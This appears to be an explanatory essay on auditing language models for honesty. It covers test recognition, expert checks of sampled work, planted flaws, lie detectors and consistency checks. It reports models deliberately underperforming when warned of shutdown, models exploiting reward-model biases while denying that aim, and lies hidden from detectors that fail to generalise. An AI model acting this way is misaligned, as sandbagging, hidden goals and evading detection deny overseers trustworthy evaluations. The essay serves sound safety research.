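Models often tell some kinds of lie far more than others. In Hopkins and colleagues' data, every model lied more than 76% of the time in settings that encouraged it to hide an ability, and less than about 32% of the time in most tests of deference. The settings applied different kinds of pressure, so the figures don't measure one underlying tendency. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a forum post, suggests that there may be no such tendency, because models behave in ways that look dishonest without a coherent motive. If dishonesty is a collection of separate habits, a model's honest answers about chemistry are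 weak evidence that it will be honest about code.

### When a model recognises a test

Honest answers on checkable questions don't show honesty on the rest if the model recognises the audit and behaves better during it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run.

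The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. But a model may also suspect that ordinary work is a test, so an auditor should measure how often it mentions tests both when it is being tested and when it isn't. If the rates are equal, the model's writing doesn't distinguish tests from ordinary work.

Recognition matters only if the model acts on it. In one setting, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) warned a model in its prompt that its operators would shut it down and delete it if its chess rating rose above 1,200. In their example, the model found the winning move without the warning but chose a losing move with it. This shows that a model's answers can depend on what it thinks a good score would lead to. It doesn't show that models work out the stakes of a test for themselves, because the prompt stated the consequences.

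Suppose an audit finds no lies on 300 usable questions, which normally supports a limit of 1%. If the model never lies when it recognises a test, only the questions it fails to recognise provide any evidence. If that happens with a share *u* of *n* questions, chosen more or less at random, the limit becomes

**upper limit on the lie rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × u)**

If the model fails to recognise one audit question in five, the upper limit on how often it lies in ordinary work is 5%, but if it recognises them all, the audit gives no upper limit.

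### Checking real work after the model has answered

An auditor can avoid this problem by replacing the test with expert checks on a random sample of the model's real work. If the auditor draws the sample after the model has answered, the model can't tell from a question whether an expert will check its answer.

For questions that experts can resolve, checking a sample of the model's answers almost completely fixes the problem with the constancy premise. It also fixes the problem with the resemblance premise, because the sample comes from the work that the developer cares about. A model that lies only when it expects to get away with it would also have a reason to be honest throughout, because the auditor might check any of its answers.

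Experts won't be able to resolve some of the questions. Suppose the auditor draws 300, and the experts settle 210 and find no lies. The upper limit on the model's lie rate for questions that experts can settle is then about 1.4%. But if the model lied on all of the other 90, its overall lie rate could be as high as 31%. A model that can judge which questions are beyond the experts could lie on exactly those. The auditor can keep the unresolved questions and try again when better tools exist, but the answers may come too late to affect the choice of this reference model.

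Delayed questions can also look like ordinary requests. A manager might ask whether a supplier will deliver on time, or whether a software update will break the billing system. Nothing about such a request suggests an audit, which largely repairs the constancy premise. Delayed questions also help with the resemblance premise, because an event settles the answer instead of an expert's opinion. But a model that is honest about next month's deliveries may still mislead people about a plan whose effects nobody will see for ten years.

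An auditor can plant a hidden flaw in a program and ask the model to review the code. The auditor knows the answer even if an expert reviewer would miss the flaw, so the audit can include questions that experts couldn't otherwise settle. This strengthens the resemblance premise, but it can weaken the constancy premise if the flaw looks artificial. Planting also covers only flaws that someone has thought of.

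A model that approves the program may have missed the flaw, so the auditor should also ask it about the same code in a neutral setting.

Developers can plant goals as well. One of the models in Wang and colleagues' tests was trained on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. It learned to exploit 47 of them and to deny any such aim. Auditors can use a model like this to test whether their questions would expose a hidden goal of that kind, but it doesn't provide ground truth about the goals of the candidate reference model.

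### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

If a detector trained on checkable lies also worked on all other lies, much of this auditing would be unnecessary. Hopkins and colleagues tried to build one by training Gemma 3 models to classify transcripts as lies or honest answers. Their average AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training whether the answer was a lie. Goyal and colleagues' probes showed a similar drop.

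Training the detector on a wider mixture of lies didn't help. Its training carried over mainly between settings that looked alike. Training on false denials of ability in one task helped it spot deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role play.

This is only indirect evidence about honesty. A person can be honest without being good at spotting other people's lies, and a model could be honest in every setting even if no detector could recognise every kind of lie. Hopkins and colleagues suggest three explanations for the failure:

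- **The model may not know why it answered as it did.** In one setting, stars marked the correct answers in the examples. The model then followed a star to a wrong answer and gave other reasons for choosing it. It may have been inventing an explanation rather than hiding the real one.
- **The model may have responded by reflex.** A model with little confidence might agree with a user without choosing to mislead anyone.
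- **The context may have changed what the model believed.** A model playing a company's spokesperson might hold different beliefs about a product recall while it plays the part.

In each case, some of the labelled lies weren't clearly lies, so the detector had no common feature to learn. If the labels were right after all, the detector's failure suggests that different lies have little in common inside the model. Only then does the failure count against the resemblance premise.

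Aletheia's Quest, a competition in July 2026, produced much better scores. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. One of them, the research group EleutherAI, reached an average AUROC of 0.926 using only the conversations and a small judge model. The judge first answered the question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then broke the reply into claims and decided whether any was false or misleading. Adding information from inside the suspect model raised the score to 0.945. Another team did slightly better on the last day, and the final ranking was to depend on test data that the teams hadn't seen.

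These scores overstate how well the detectors would do on uncheckable questions. One of the competition's two validation sets was easy enough that the organisers' judge averaged 0.961 on it. More importantly, EleutherAI's judge relied on knowing the answers. To show how much this can help a judge, the team collected 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, saying that it didn't know. Because the replies were identical, they couldn't reveal which ones were lies, yet three judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question predicted which replies were lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

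Language models learn from much of the same text, so the questions one model can answer are a good guide to those another can answer. This guide fails for questions that only the audited model can answer. Detectors that read activations can be used without the answer, but EleutherAI found them unreliable. Each of the five simple probes it re-tested gave lies lower deception scores than honest answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

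### Consistency checks

*Consistency checks* compare a model's answers with each other, so an auditor can use them even when nobody knows the truth. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance that a plan will raise unemployment. In other conversations, it puts the chance at 60% if there is a recession and 15% if there isn't, and gives a recession a 40% chance. Those figures imply

**0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 15% = 33%**

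At least one of the model's answers must be wrong. The mismatch may come from poor arithmetic, but if it appears only when the model answers the plan's supporters, it looks more like dishonesty.

Long questioning makes a false story harder to maintain. If a lying model has a 90% chance of keeping its story consistent on each related question, independently of the others, it has a 12% chance of staying consistent across twenty questions.

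Researchers have applied the same idea to activations. In *contrast-consistent search*, a probe gives one score, *p₁*, to a statement marked as true and another, *p₂*, to the same statement marked as false. Training looks for the probe with the lowest

**loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²**

Neither term requires a human to label any statement. The first is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its opposite should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

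But when "true" becomes "false", a statement's agreement with the user or with a political party reverses along with its truth. Canavan and colleagues tested this with statements from a fact-checking website. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, almost every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by correctness. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods where they have no correct answers to compare with.

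A model that reports what experts would conclude presents the same difficulty. Expert opinion is mostly consistent, even where it is wrong, so the model can repeat it without inventing a story. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a check for this weakness. It compares a case where a diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show the same picture. Experts would see the same picture in both cases, so a model that reports their conclusions must give the same answers. The check therefore rewards models whose answers change. But a model could earn that reward by changing its answer about some irrelevant detail while still claiming that the stolen diamond is safe.

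An auditor can measure what share of lies consistency checks catch on questions with known answers, then use that share to estimate the lie rate on uncheckable questions. If the checks catch 60% of known lies and expose lies on 3% of uncheckable questions, the estimated lie rate on the uncheckable questions is 5%. This assumes that lies are equally easy to catch on both kinds of question. They are probably harder to catch on uncheckable questions, because there the model's answers only have to be consistent with each other.
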